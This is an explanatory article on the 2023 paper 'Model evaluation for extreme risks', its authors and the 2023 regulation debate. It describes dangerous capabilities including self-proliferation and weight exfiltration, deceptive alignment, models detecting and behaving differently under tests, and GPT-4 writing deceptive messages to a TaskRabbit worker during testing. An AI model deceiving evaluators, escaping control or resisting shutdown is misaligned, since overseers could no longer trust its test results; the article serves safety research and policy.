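# "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023): its authors, its setting and its reception

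## What the paper proposed

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, is a research paper about testing AI models for the ability and the tendency to cause harm on a very large scale. Its twenty-one authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete to build the most capable AI models, and at research institutes and universities. They argued that developers of such models should test them before, during and after training, and use the results in deciding whether to train or release a model at all.

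"Model evaluation for extreme risks" concerns general-purpose models, which are AI models that can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models pick up their abilities in training, and developers find out afterwards what they can do, sometimes to their surprise. Researchers call this process "model evaluation". By 2023, developers routinely checked their models for racial and gender bias, untruthfulness, toxic language and the recitation of copyrighted text, but very few evaluations looked for the ability to cause a catastrophe. The paper proposed adding evaluations of that kind.

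*Model evaluation for extreme risks* appeared on arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 24 May 2023. Google DeepMind announced it the next day in *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023), a blog post by the lead author, Shevlane. In a second version, dated 22 September, the authors corrected some typing errors and added one reference without changing the argument.

### What counts as extreme

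Shevlane and colleagues define an extreme risk as one that could lead to tens of thousands of lives lost, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order. Their examples of disruption are a war between states, "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse" and the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. Eroded discourse would be much harder to identify than a war, because people could argue for years over whether it had happened and how much to blame on a model.

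To show that the worry was not a fringe one, the authors cite a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, the field that language models come from. In it, 36% of respondents thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. (That is a judgment of what is plausible. It does not tell us how likely they thought it.)

The authors expected the danger to appear first in frontier models. They defined these, loosely by their own account, as models that are about as capable as the best existing ones, or more so, and that differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Capability matters because mass harm is hard to cause, and even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail at it. The differences matter too, since researchers understand a new kind of model less well.

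Assessing the model itself departed from much of the regulation then under discussion. The European Union's draft AI Act, for instance, listed "high-risk" applications. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" did not object to that, but argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could do harm even in a use that looked innocuous, so regulators would need to assess the model as well as the use.

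### Two questions and a rule of thumb

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed two kinds of tests. "Dangerous capability evaluations" test whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, and "alignment evaluations" test whether it is inclined to. Alignment is the match between how a model behaves and what its developer intended. A developer needs both kinds of tests because someone else could misuse a well-behaved model that has dangerous abilities.

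The paper gives a non-exhaustive list of nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness, and self-proliferation. A model has the weapons acquisition capability if, for example, it can give someone workable instructions for assembling a biological weapon. Self-proliferation covers a model that could break out of the computer system where its developer runs it, earn money (the paper's examples are online piecework and ransomware), rent computing power and operate many other AI systems, or copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

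A model has situational awareness if it can tell whether it is in training, under test or in real use, and knows such things as which company trained it. This is on the list because it would help a misaligned model escape human oversight. It would also make the tests unreliable, since the model could behave differently when it knew it was being tested.

A model could contribute to a disaster without having every ability the disaster requires, because users, hired workers or other AI systems could supply the rest. Partly for this reason, the authors' cautious rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming misuse, misalignment or both. To release such a model, a developer needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model will behave as intended.

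Under this assumption, a developer cannot answer an alarming capability result by pointing out that its customers are decent people and its model has behaved well so far. The burden of proof falls on the developer, and it is unclear whether any developer could have met it. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed that alignment evaluations check, among other things, whether a model pursues long-term goals of its own, seeks power, resists being shut down or can be drawn into collusion with other AI systems against human interests. The paper predicted that these would be the hardest tests to build. A chatbot's statement that it does not object to being shut down is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it.

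*Model evaluation for extreme risks* suggested testing models in as many different settings as possible, staging temptations ("honeypots"), studying how behaviour carries over from one setting to another, and examining a model's internal workings as well as its outputs. Much of this was still a research programme in 2023, so the rule, taken literally, came close to forbidding the release of any model that met its description. Developers have since built up a more regular practice. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, and explains where each falls short.

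### One model through the workflow

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" centers on a plan for connecting test results to decisions. Suppose, for example, that a company intends to train a language model much larger than its last one.

Before training a new model, the company tests its previous model and the small experimental ones that its researchers built while developing the new design. If, for example, the tests show that skill at finding security holes in software climbs steeply with model size, the researchers extend the curve to forecast the new model's skill. The tests need to cover a wide range of difficulty to produce a curve they can extend. The forecast goes into a training risk assessment, which informs the decision whether to begin. The company could go ahead, hold off and study the cause, change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model. Shevlane and colleagues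 add that, in a mature system of regulation, going ahead with a risky run could require approval from an outside auditor or a regulator, which is close to what others were calling licensing.

Our company goes ahead, repeating the tests at regular intervals during training to decide whether to continue. If a result is worrying enough, the company should pause the run. The authors knew that pausing would be disruptive, so they advised having other useful work ready for the idle computers and avoiding firm promises to customers or investors about release dates. They also insisted that any fix address the underlying problem, because simply training the model until it passes may hide the problem without solving it.

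Once training ends, three groups test the finished model:

- The company's own staff, who know the design and have the deepest access. The authors suggest a safety team that is independent of the model's builders and reports directly to the company's leaders.
- Outside researchers, probably working through an interface that lets them query the model without holding a copy.
- Independent auditors, whose findings feed a judgment on whether the model is safe to release.

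"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed that evaluators try to uncover a model's hidden abilities through careful prompting or extra training. They should also test the model alone and with the tools and filters that customers would get. The results would go into a deployment risk assessment, which would inform decisions about whether to release the model and under what restrictions.

If the model turns out to be very good at hacking but otherwise well behaved, the company might release it to a few customers, without web access and with a filter on its outputs. An appendix lists nine ways a release can vary, including the number of users, how much the model may do on its own, and whether users may retrain it. The authors warn that even a small release could be too dangerous if the model is sufficiently capable and badly aligned. Use inside the company could also need testing, because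 a model that helps engineers write code might be able to plant subtle flaws in it.

After release, the company widens access gradually and monitors how the model is used. Users will find unforeseen applications, and the company should write new tests in response. It should also retest the model before any update that could raise the risk, such as connecting it to new tools. The company uses these results to keep reviewing whether to extend, restrict or end the release. If a release looks unsafe in hindsight, an outside audit could examine how the company came to approve it.

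The paper also proposes that the company report what it finds through incident reports to other developers and regulators, risk assessments that outsiders can criticise before release, scientific papers, and demonstrations for people such as politicians. The company would also protect the model against theft and tampering by insiders, outsiders (including hostile states), and the model itself.

Much of what the paper proposed now has a counterpart in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has sections on weapons and cybersecurity risks, independent outside testing, monitoring after launch, and whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed.

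### Who should do what

The paper ends by recommending that frontier developers do four things: invest in research on evaluations for extreme risks; adopt internal policies for running the evaluations, reporting them and acting on the results; support outside researchers, including with access to models; and educate policymakers and help set standards. It does not propose making any of these a legal requirement.

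There are also four for policymakers:

1. Track dangerous capabilities and progress in alignment, possibly through a formal reporting process.
2. Invest in outside safety evaluation, and create venues where developers, academics and officials can discuss it.
3. Mandate external audits of highly capable general-purpose models and of their developers' risk assessments. *This asks for legal force.*
4. Write extreme-risk evaluations into the regulation of deployment, making clear that developers should not deploy models that pose extreme risks. *This also asks for legal force.*

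A reporting process could be compulsory as well, but the paper does not specify. It says that developers "should" do the things on their list, while policymakers "could" do the things on theirs, so it presents mandatory audits as an option.

### What the tests might miss

Shevlane and colleagues announce "at least five limitations" and then list six, a slip that remained in the September revision. Some dangers depend on the world outside the model, including tools that do not exist when it is tested. Nobody can anticipate every route to disaster, especially those a very capable model might find. Some abilities appear only at larger scale, which makes forecasts from small models a less reliable basis for deciding whether to train a larger one. There were also few outside auditors in 2023.

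Some properties of a model are also hard to detect. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps markedly improved its performance. A model with situational awareness could also deliberately behave well during a test. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" calls this deceptive alignment and gives it as one reason not to rely on behavioural tests alone.

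There is now evidence for half of that worry, that models can tell when they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of tests and real use and asked twelve models to tell which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect sorting, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The models were answering a direct question, so the results don't show whether they spot tests unprompted. An international report chaired by Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, found that some models can also alter their behaviour when they detect a test, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

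It is less clear whether models behave better or worse when they are tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had warned that models might behave better in tests than in real use. A gap in the other direction is still a problem for anyone who wants to predict real-world behaviour from test scores.

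The sixth limitation is overtrust: a company might release a risky model because it passed. Here the authors' list of limitations runs into a separate list of hazards that the testing itself could create. If test questions leak into the training data, or a developer trains its model to pass an audit, a good score stops meaning anything. They compare the deliberate version to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and suggest keeping some tests private. There is a slower form of the same trouble, which to my eye—

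## The twenty-one authors and how rivals came to sign one paper

Ten of the twenty-one authors of *Model evaluation for extreme risks* worked at Google DeepMind. Another three worked for its competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the remaining eight were at research institutes and universities. Shevlane and colleagues give these affiliations:

| Organisation | Authors |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Toby Shevlane, Sebastian Farquhar, Mary Phuong, Nahema Marchal, Lewis Ho, Will Hawkins, Been Kim, Iason Gabriel, Vijay Bolina, Allan Dafoe |
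| OpenAI | Jade Leung, Daniel Kokotajlo |
| Anthropic | Jack Clark |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Ben Garfinkel, Markus Anderljung |
| Alignment Research Center | Paul Christiano |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Jess Whittlestone |
| Université de Montréal and Mila | Yoshua Bengio |
| University of Cambridge | Shahar Avin |
| University of Oxford and Collective Intelligence Project | Divya Siddarth |
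| University of Toronto | Noam Kolt |

Before he wrote about testing models, Shevlane wrote about who should get to use them. His Oxford doctorate examined decisions about releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, according to his profile on Founder Lodge, a directory of start-ups. In early 2022 he published two pieces on sharing powerful models. One of them, *Structured access*, discusses a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it secret, in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets other people use it through an interface, where the developer can set limits. The 2023 paper cites this work when it discusses access for outside researchers and protection against misuse.

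Bengio, the best-known of the outside authors, is a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, the technique behind today's models. In March 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models. Clark had worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Christiano had also worked at OpenAI, as Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) mentions, and had left to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Whittlestone led AI policy work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

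Several of the authors had ties to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a small research institute that began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Garfinkel and Anderljung worked there in 2023. Leung, by then the governance lead at OpenAI, had helped to found GovAI and had run its research and partnerships, according to its staff profile *Jade Leung*. Dafoe, the last-named author, was also a founder and had since moved to DeepMind. GovAI had published one of Shevlane's 2022 pieces on its website. The institute therefore had ties to authors at two of the three companies before anyone drafted the paper.

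Nobody from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer signed the paper, though Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, appears in the acknowledgements for comments and discussion.

Meta's absence matters because the proposed workflow depends on developers keeping control of their models. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" calls for a developer to narrow or end a release after a bad result, which is impossible once strangers hold copies. Meta had begun giving researchers copies of its LLaMA language model in February 2023, and within about a week the weights had leaked onto the open internet. Chinese companies could also ignore whatever three Western competitors agreed on, and while regulators who took the paper's advice could in principle constrain Meta, they had no obvious way to constrain a company in Beijing.

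### From a February workshop to a May paper

In the acknowledgements, the authors thank the participants of two events in February 2023: a virtual discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations. Steven Adler, Anne le Roux and Jade Leung organised the workshop. Adler and Leung worked at OpenAI, so OpenAI staff were bringing people together on this subject three months before DeepMind announced the paper, and a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The authors do not list who attended.

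"Model evaluation for extreme risks" gives access dates for some of the web pages it cites, ranging from 18 March to 26 April. Much of the drafting therefore probably took place in the weeks after GPT-4 came out on 14 March, when the first public accounts of this kind of testing had just appeared.

Eight of the twenty-one authors had already worked together on one or both of two earlier reports. Avin, Clark, Dafoe, Farquhar and Garfinkel were among the twenty-six people who wrote *The malicious use of artificial intelligence*, a 2018 report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. Avin, Clark and Dafoe, along with Anderljung, Bengio and Leung, were also among the fifty-nine who wrote *Toward trustworthy AI development*, a 2020 report on how developers could let outsiders check their claims. Miles Brundage, the first-named author of both reports, did not sign the 2023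 paper but appears in its acknowledgements.

Some of the paper's ideas came from its co-authors' earlier work. Shevlane and colleagues cite the 2018 report when they discuss deliberate misuse, and the 2020 report when they propose that developers tell one another about worrying test results. When they suggest that governments track dangerous capabilities, they cite a 2021 paper by co-authors Whittlestone and Clark on why and how governments should monitor AI development.

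By 2023 Clark and Dafoe worked for rival companies, Anthropic and DeepMind, but they had already co-authored work on AI policy at least twice. Shared authorship is weak evidence of shared opinion, especially on a report with fifty-nine authors.

### The tests already under way

The authors could also cite work their organisations had started. ARC Evals, the evaluation team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, was building tests of self-proliferation and had tried them on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wide release. In March 2023 it reported that the versions it had tested did not appear capable of self-proliferation.

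During the GPT-4 work, ARC used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues cite the episode in their list of hazards because a test like this affects people outside the laboratory. The ordinary danger is upsetting a hired worker, but at the extreme, a badly run test of whether a model can spread itself could cause it to do so. They recommend that auditors and other testers set up safety protocols where needed.

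OpenAI and the red team it had recruited to look for faults in GPT-4 tested the model's skill in cybersecurity operations and its ability to buy certain chemical compounds. At Google DeepMind, Phuong led a project on manipulation that used a game called "Make-me-say". In the game, a language model talks with a person, who doesn't know its aim, and tries to get them to say a word the researchers have chosen in advance. The result is clear, since the person either says the word or doesn't, and the stakes are low enough to run the game safely. It is much less clear how far skill at the game carries over to talking someone into something harmful.

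All three companies had some involvement in testing for dangerous capabilities by the time their employees signed, but the tests differed. ARC Evals had examined models from two of the companies, and the paper mentions no ARC test of a DeepMind model. OpenAI was looking at hacking and chemicals, while DeepMind was looking at manipulation. Nobody could have used these tests to rank GPT-4, Claude and a DeepMind model by how dangerous they were.

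ARC's position was also a little awkward. Along with employees of two companies whose models ARC had tested, its founder recommended that developers give outside evaluators more access and that governments consider mandatory audits. ARC was a nonprofit and the advice may well have been good, but following it would have made groups like ARC more important.

### A shared standard or a circle of colleagues

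The author list is some evidence that rivals were converging on a common safety standard. Employees of three companies in a commercial race publicly agreed that worrying results should sometimes stop a training run. They also suggested that industry standards or regulation set a minimum testing period before release. This would help a cautious company, because its competitors would have to wait as well. Google DeepMind promoted the paper on its website, where Shevlane listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the places his co-authors worked.

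A less flattering account is that a small group of like-minded people, many of whom had known one another for years, wrote down what they already believed. The author list supports this account, since ten authors came from DeepMind and only three from its two competitors combined. Clark was the only company founder among those three. All the authors signed as individuals, and the paper does not commit Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic to run any tests.

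It also helped that the authors left the hardest questions open. They wrote that a "sufficiently concerning" result should delay training, but set no score that would count as one. They also wrote that risk assessments would "inform (or bind)" a company's decisions. A chief executive can release a model despite an assessment that only informs the decision, but not despite one that binds it. Three rival companies would have had far more trouble choosing between the two than their employees had agreeing on a sentence that allowed both.

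"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists the sharing of test results between rivals as a hazard. Sharing is meant to make companies more careful, but competition could have the opposite effect. Suppose one company tells another, before release, that its new model is unusually good at finding security holes. Dangerous abilities often rise with general ability, so the second company can infer that a better product is coming. It may then rush its own launch and spend less time on safety to catch up.

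Their answer was to lean more on alignment results, which say less about how good a product the model will be. They sketched a possible reporting policy between developers:

- A company promptly reports unexpected or important alignment problems. It describes the model's training only in outline, unless the others need the details, for instance because a certain class of training methods is causing the problem.
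- A company reports when a model passes certain thresholds of dangerous capability. The thresholds can be high, so that the report gives little away, and the company keeps further detail until release.

This is a reasonable compromise, but a company that reports crossing a high threshold still tells its rivals that it is ahead and that the capability is achievable. The authors warn elsewhere about revealing that something can be done, recalling a remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it could work. Meanwhile, a company that withholds the details until release leaves its competitors to train similar models without knowing what to look for. High thresholds make this second problem worse because the warning comes later, while low ones reveal more about the product.

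The authors offer this policy "for illustration", which suggests that the three companies had not agreed on a shared standard. Any agreement would probably have appeared here, in rules about what each company must tell the others. The authors also had a more ambitious idea, that regulators could keep lists of high-risk or banned training methods and update them after a serious incident report, but regulators did not yet have any such role.

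The circle of colleagues therefore explains the paper better than companies coming to the same view does. But the two explanations overlap, because the colleagues worked at those companies. They could agree in public on what to test for and when, and then argue for it at work, though their signatures didn't guarantee that their employers would listen.

### Where the authors went

Two of the authors soon moved into government bodies that test AI models. Leung left OpenAI in October 2023 for the British organisation now called the AI Security Institute, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025). She became its chief technology officer, and in August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to him and to the technology secretary, according to the government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*.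 She stepped back from both full-time posts at the end of September 2026. She became vice-chair of the institute, security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce and a part-time visiting fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), which also credits her with a leading role in setting up the institute and building its technical research.

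Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his job was to design and run tests of frontier models for capabilities that bear on national security. This was close to what he and his co-authors had asked for. He stayed on as a senior technical adviser when the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so he served under two administrations.

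In September 2026 Christiano joined the boards of both OpenAI and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. He also sits on the foundation board's safety and security committee, which, according to the foundation, oversees safety practices across all of OpenAI. He has now been an OpenAI employee, the founder of a group that tested its model from outside, a government official working on tests of frontier models, and one of OpenAI's directors. This gives him a lot of relevant experience, but it also shows how few people there are to fill these posts, which was part of the original worry about a small network.

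Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts of how AI might develop. The research institute Epoch AI also lists him as an adviser on its staff page. In 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer designs for AI systems. Clark was still at Anthropic that year.

Shevlane left DeepMind after two and a half years and co-founded Mantic, a London company that uses AI to forecast world events. His co-founder, Ben Day, has a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge. The company launched publicly in August 2025 with $4 million in early funding, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). Its system uses AI agents to research a question, then a language model to estimate the probabilities. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking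 Machines Lab, Mantic staff wrote that the system beat most of the professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament.

Mantic has also trained a model for the task, starting from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Its researchers trained the model on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?", rewarding it for putting more probability on what happened. Its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. That put it about level with the best general-purpose models they compared it with.

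Under "political strategy" in the 2023 paper's table of dangerous capabilities, Shevlane and his co-authors gave the example of a model that could score highly in forecasting competitions on global affairs.

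## The argument over regulating frontier AI in 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* came out while politicians, companies and researchers were arguing about whether governments should control the most capable AI models, and how. Most of the positions took shape within eleven weeks:

- 14 March: OpenAI released GPT-4.
- 22 March: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called for a pause in training anything more powerful.
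- 16 May: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a licensing agency.
- 24 May: the paper appeared. On the same day the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
- 25 May: Microsoft published its own proposals for licensing.
- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

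Sunak and his guests discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). They also discussed voluntary safety measures, and the company heads agreed to work with a new government taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. The official account doesn't mention the paper.

### The case for licences

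Under a licensing rule, a developer needs a government's permission to train or release certain models. At the Senate hearing, John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness which two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman gave three, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023):

1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and could take the licence away.
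2. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, which Altman called "dangerous capability evaluations". One would check whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
3. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the required thresholds, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

Eight days later Shevlane and his co-authors, two of whom worked for Altman, used the same name for the same kind of test.

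Altman did not think GPT-4 needed a licence. He wanted the scheme ready for much more powerful systems, with room left for start-ups, researchers and open-source developers to work. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on which models to cover, he said the easiest measure was the computing power used in training, though the threshold would have to move as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on ability and, speaking off the cuff, suggested covering any model that could manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, or help to create new biological agents.

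Microsoft, OpenAI's closest partner, took a similar position. Its president, Brad Smith, argued in Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) that existing law could handle most uses of AI but that highly capable models needed a new agency and licences. Microsoft also wanted licences for the data centres that train and run these models, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). It proposed a rule borrowed from banking that would require companies supplying powerful AI for sensitive uses to know who their customers are. By September, two senators from the hearing, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had drafted a framework that included licensing, and Microsoft endorsed many of its principles in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023).

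*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, made the most careful version of the case. It explained why rules for particular uses, such as policing or medicine, would not be enough. A model can have dangerous abilities that nobody notices until after its release, and its developer can't reliably stop people from getting round its safeguards. Models also spread, as the leak of Meta's LLaMA had shown. Training one of the best models cost tens of millions of dollars, but running a copy cost far less. Others can also imitate a model without having a copy of it. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by giving LLaMA extra training, though their version fell short of the original.

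The twenty-four authors, seven of whom had also signed the evaluation paper, proposed that governments build up regulation from three parts:

- Standards. Developers, academics, safety and ethics experts and consumer representatives would work out safety standards, which could later become law. The authors' starter list closely followed the evaluation paper's plan for testing, outside scrutiny, cautious release and monitoring.
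- Reporting. Regulators would find out what developers were building, through compulsory disclosure, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers.
- Compliance. Voluntary certification would come first, but the authors doubted that it would be enough. A supervisory authority could publicly name companies that broke the rules, fine them or bar them from the market. Beyond that lay licences for release, and perhaps for training too.

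The authors' reason for a training licence was that a thief can steal a model before its release, and that a company may already be using it internally. Such a licence sounds extreme because it would regulate research, but they pointed out that the United States requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and makes most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens register with the government. An AI training licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new run.

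Anderljung and colleagues were less eager for licences than their critics suggested. They thought licences "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where other rules looked inadequate, and warned that requiring them for the models of 2023 could be excessive. They also admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulator to use. As a first approximation, they suggested a threshold of about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, probably more than anyone had yet used.

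### The case for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. More than 31,000 people, including Bengio, eventually signed it.

The letter argued that any company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors, so the pause had to be public, verifiable and common to all the main developers. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would have to show that a system was safe before training it, when stopping is easiest. The letter quoted OpenAI's recent statement that independent review before training might become important at some point, and said that point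 had arrived.

Altman told the senators he didn't know what would happen when a six-month pause ended. He wanted audits and safety tests to decide when to stop, "not a calendar clock pause". He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, so a pause might have affected his company little. Blumenthal worried that adversaries would carry on regardless. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter and was also testifying, said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally". He would let research continue but stop companies from releasing a model to a hundred million people until they made a good case that it was safe.

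In April 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* recommended compulsory outside audits and certification before release. Governments would require a risk assessment for access to large amounts of computing power, and AI chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. Developers of general-purpose models would be strictly liable for harm, meaning they would have to pay even if they had not been careless.

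The institute adopted a plan for a national AI agency from the economist Anton Korinek, who soon afterwards co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. Supporters of a pause and supporters of licences were therefore asking for many of the same institutions, but they disagreed about whether training should wait until those institutions existed.

Developers did not pause training. On 30 May, the Future of Life Institute complained in *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023) of "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". In October it joined the youth group Encode Justice in an open letter calling for licensing. By September 2025 it was demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

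### The case against licences

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing restricts only people who apply for a licence. To catch the others, governments would have to monitor data centres, and do so more intrusively as training got cheaper.

Training AI models was getting cheaper quickly. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. If language models followed the same path, one that cost $100 million to train would cost a little over $2 million seven years later. Kapoor and Narayanan gave the example of Falcon, one of the best open-source language models of the time, which took 384 chips and 60 days to train, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the cloud prices they quote, that would cost between roughly $800,000 and $2.3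 million. Falcon was much less capable than GPT-4, but they argued from the trend in costs that a licensing scheme would "at most, buy a few years of time".

A delay of a few years could help a great deal if people used it to prepare. For example, Anderljung and colleagues wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, and a delay would give those companies time to start. If nobody prepares, licensing only postpones the problem and has drawbacks in the meantime.

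Kapoor and Narayanan also objected to letting only a handful of companies build the best models. Thousands of products would depend on the same few models, so a security flaw in one model would affect every product built on it. If a hiring model rejected a job applicant, every employer using it could turn that person away. The companies would also gain power over what people can say to a chatbot and hear from it, and could dismiss their critics as outsiders who had never seen a frontier model. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted a wide range of academics, companies and nonprofits to build and test advanced models instead.

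Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, took this further in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, his reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*. Howard (2023) compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, and argued that nobody can guarantee that a pen will never be used to write a blackmail note. A regulator who insists on safe models will therefore let the public use them only through a narrow, supervised service, while the companies keep the full versions. If AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of licensing fear, those companies could become more powerful than any state, and everybody else would have a strong reason to steal a model or train one in secret. On this view, restricting AI to a few companies becomes a worse policy the more dangerous AI is.

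This argument is the hardest for supporters of licensing to answer, because it starts from their own assumption. Anderljung and colleagues conceded part of it, writing that regulation can strengthen established companies and that a regulator without enough expertise can fall under the influence of the industry it supervises. Their remedies included subsidies for smaller developers and a waiting period before officials could take jobs in the industry. Those might help a newcomer compete but would not give the public the full models.

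Howard wanted governments to regulate the use of AI but not its development. He thought anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure, such as a chemical laboratory, should have to disclose it, and that the riskiest connections should need an audit first. He reasoned that training a model cannot be harmful because a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it. The premise is true, but liability for misuse does little to deter a hostile government or a criminal whom nobody can find. Criminals would ignore Howard's rules as readily as they would ignore Kapoor and Narayanan's hypothetical licence.

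### The case for dealing with present harms first

Other critics thought the discussion was about the wrong dangers. The letter calling for a pause opened by citing a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues on the harms of large language models. Within days the four published a reply, objecting that the letter dwelt on imagined future minds when companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and reproducing prejudice. They wanted companies to disclose what data they trained on and to answer for what their products did.

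AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023) urged lawmakers to begin by enforcing existing laws rather than wait for a new agency. People were already suing over defamation, copyright and privacy, and officials could support the strongest cases in court. Christina Montgomery of IBM made a similar point at the hearing, noting that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is already liable, whether a person or a program made the decision. She wanted rules for high-risk uses, such as elections, and opposed a new agency. Hawley suggested simply letting anyone harmed by AI sue its maker. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade and that the law had gaps, such as on large-scale misinformation.

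Present harms have identifiable victims and evidence that courts can examine, while an AI-designed plague has no known victims yet. Talk of extinction may also suit a company that would rather discuss its future products than its present ones. Howard quoted critics who said such talk "takes the air out of more pressing issues".

The Senate hearing is some evidence against that last claim. Altman asked for an agency to oversee far more powerful systems, but the senators spent most of their time on elections, jobs, copyright, privacy and children. Alex Padilla asked about people who don't speak English, because most research on unfair treatment by language models had looked only at English. The London meeting was a better example of what the critics feared. According to the published account, the discussion ranged from disinformation to existential threats, with no mention of discrimination.

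Marcus complained that outsiders didn't know what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, which made it hard to judge the model's biases. He added that without this information nobody could tell whether a model had solved a test problem or remembered it. Shevlane and his co-authors had the same worry. A law that forced companies to describe their data would therefore help people testing for dangerous abilities as well as people studying bias.

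### Where the evaluation paper fitted

Licensing and pausing both depend on being able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and this is where "Model evaluation for extreme risks" had most to offer. Shevlane and colleagues compared their tests to those that safety rules for food, drugs, cars and airliners already rely on. An agency of the kind Altman wanted could hardly operate without such tests.

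Model evaluations are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. If a model writes a working cyberattack in a test, a regulator has good grounds for refusing a licence, but if it doesn't, the testers may just not have found the right prompt. This makes "beyond a reasonable doubt" a very demanding standard, and it is consistent with Howard's view that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe. Shevlane and his co-authors did not claim that anyone could with the tests available in 2023.

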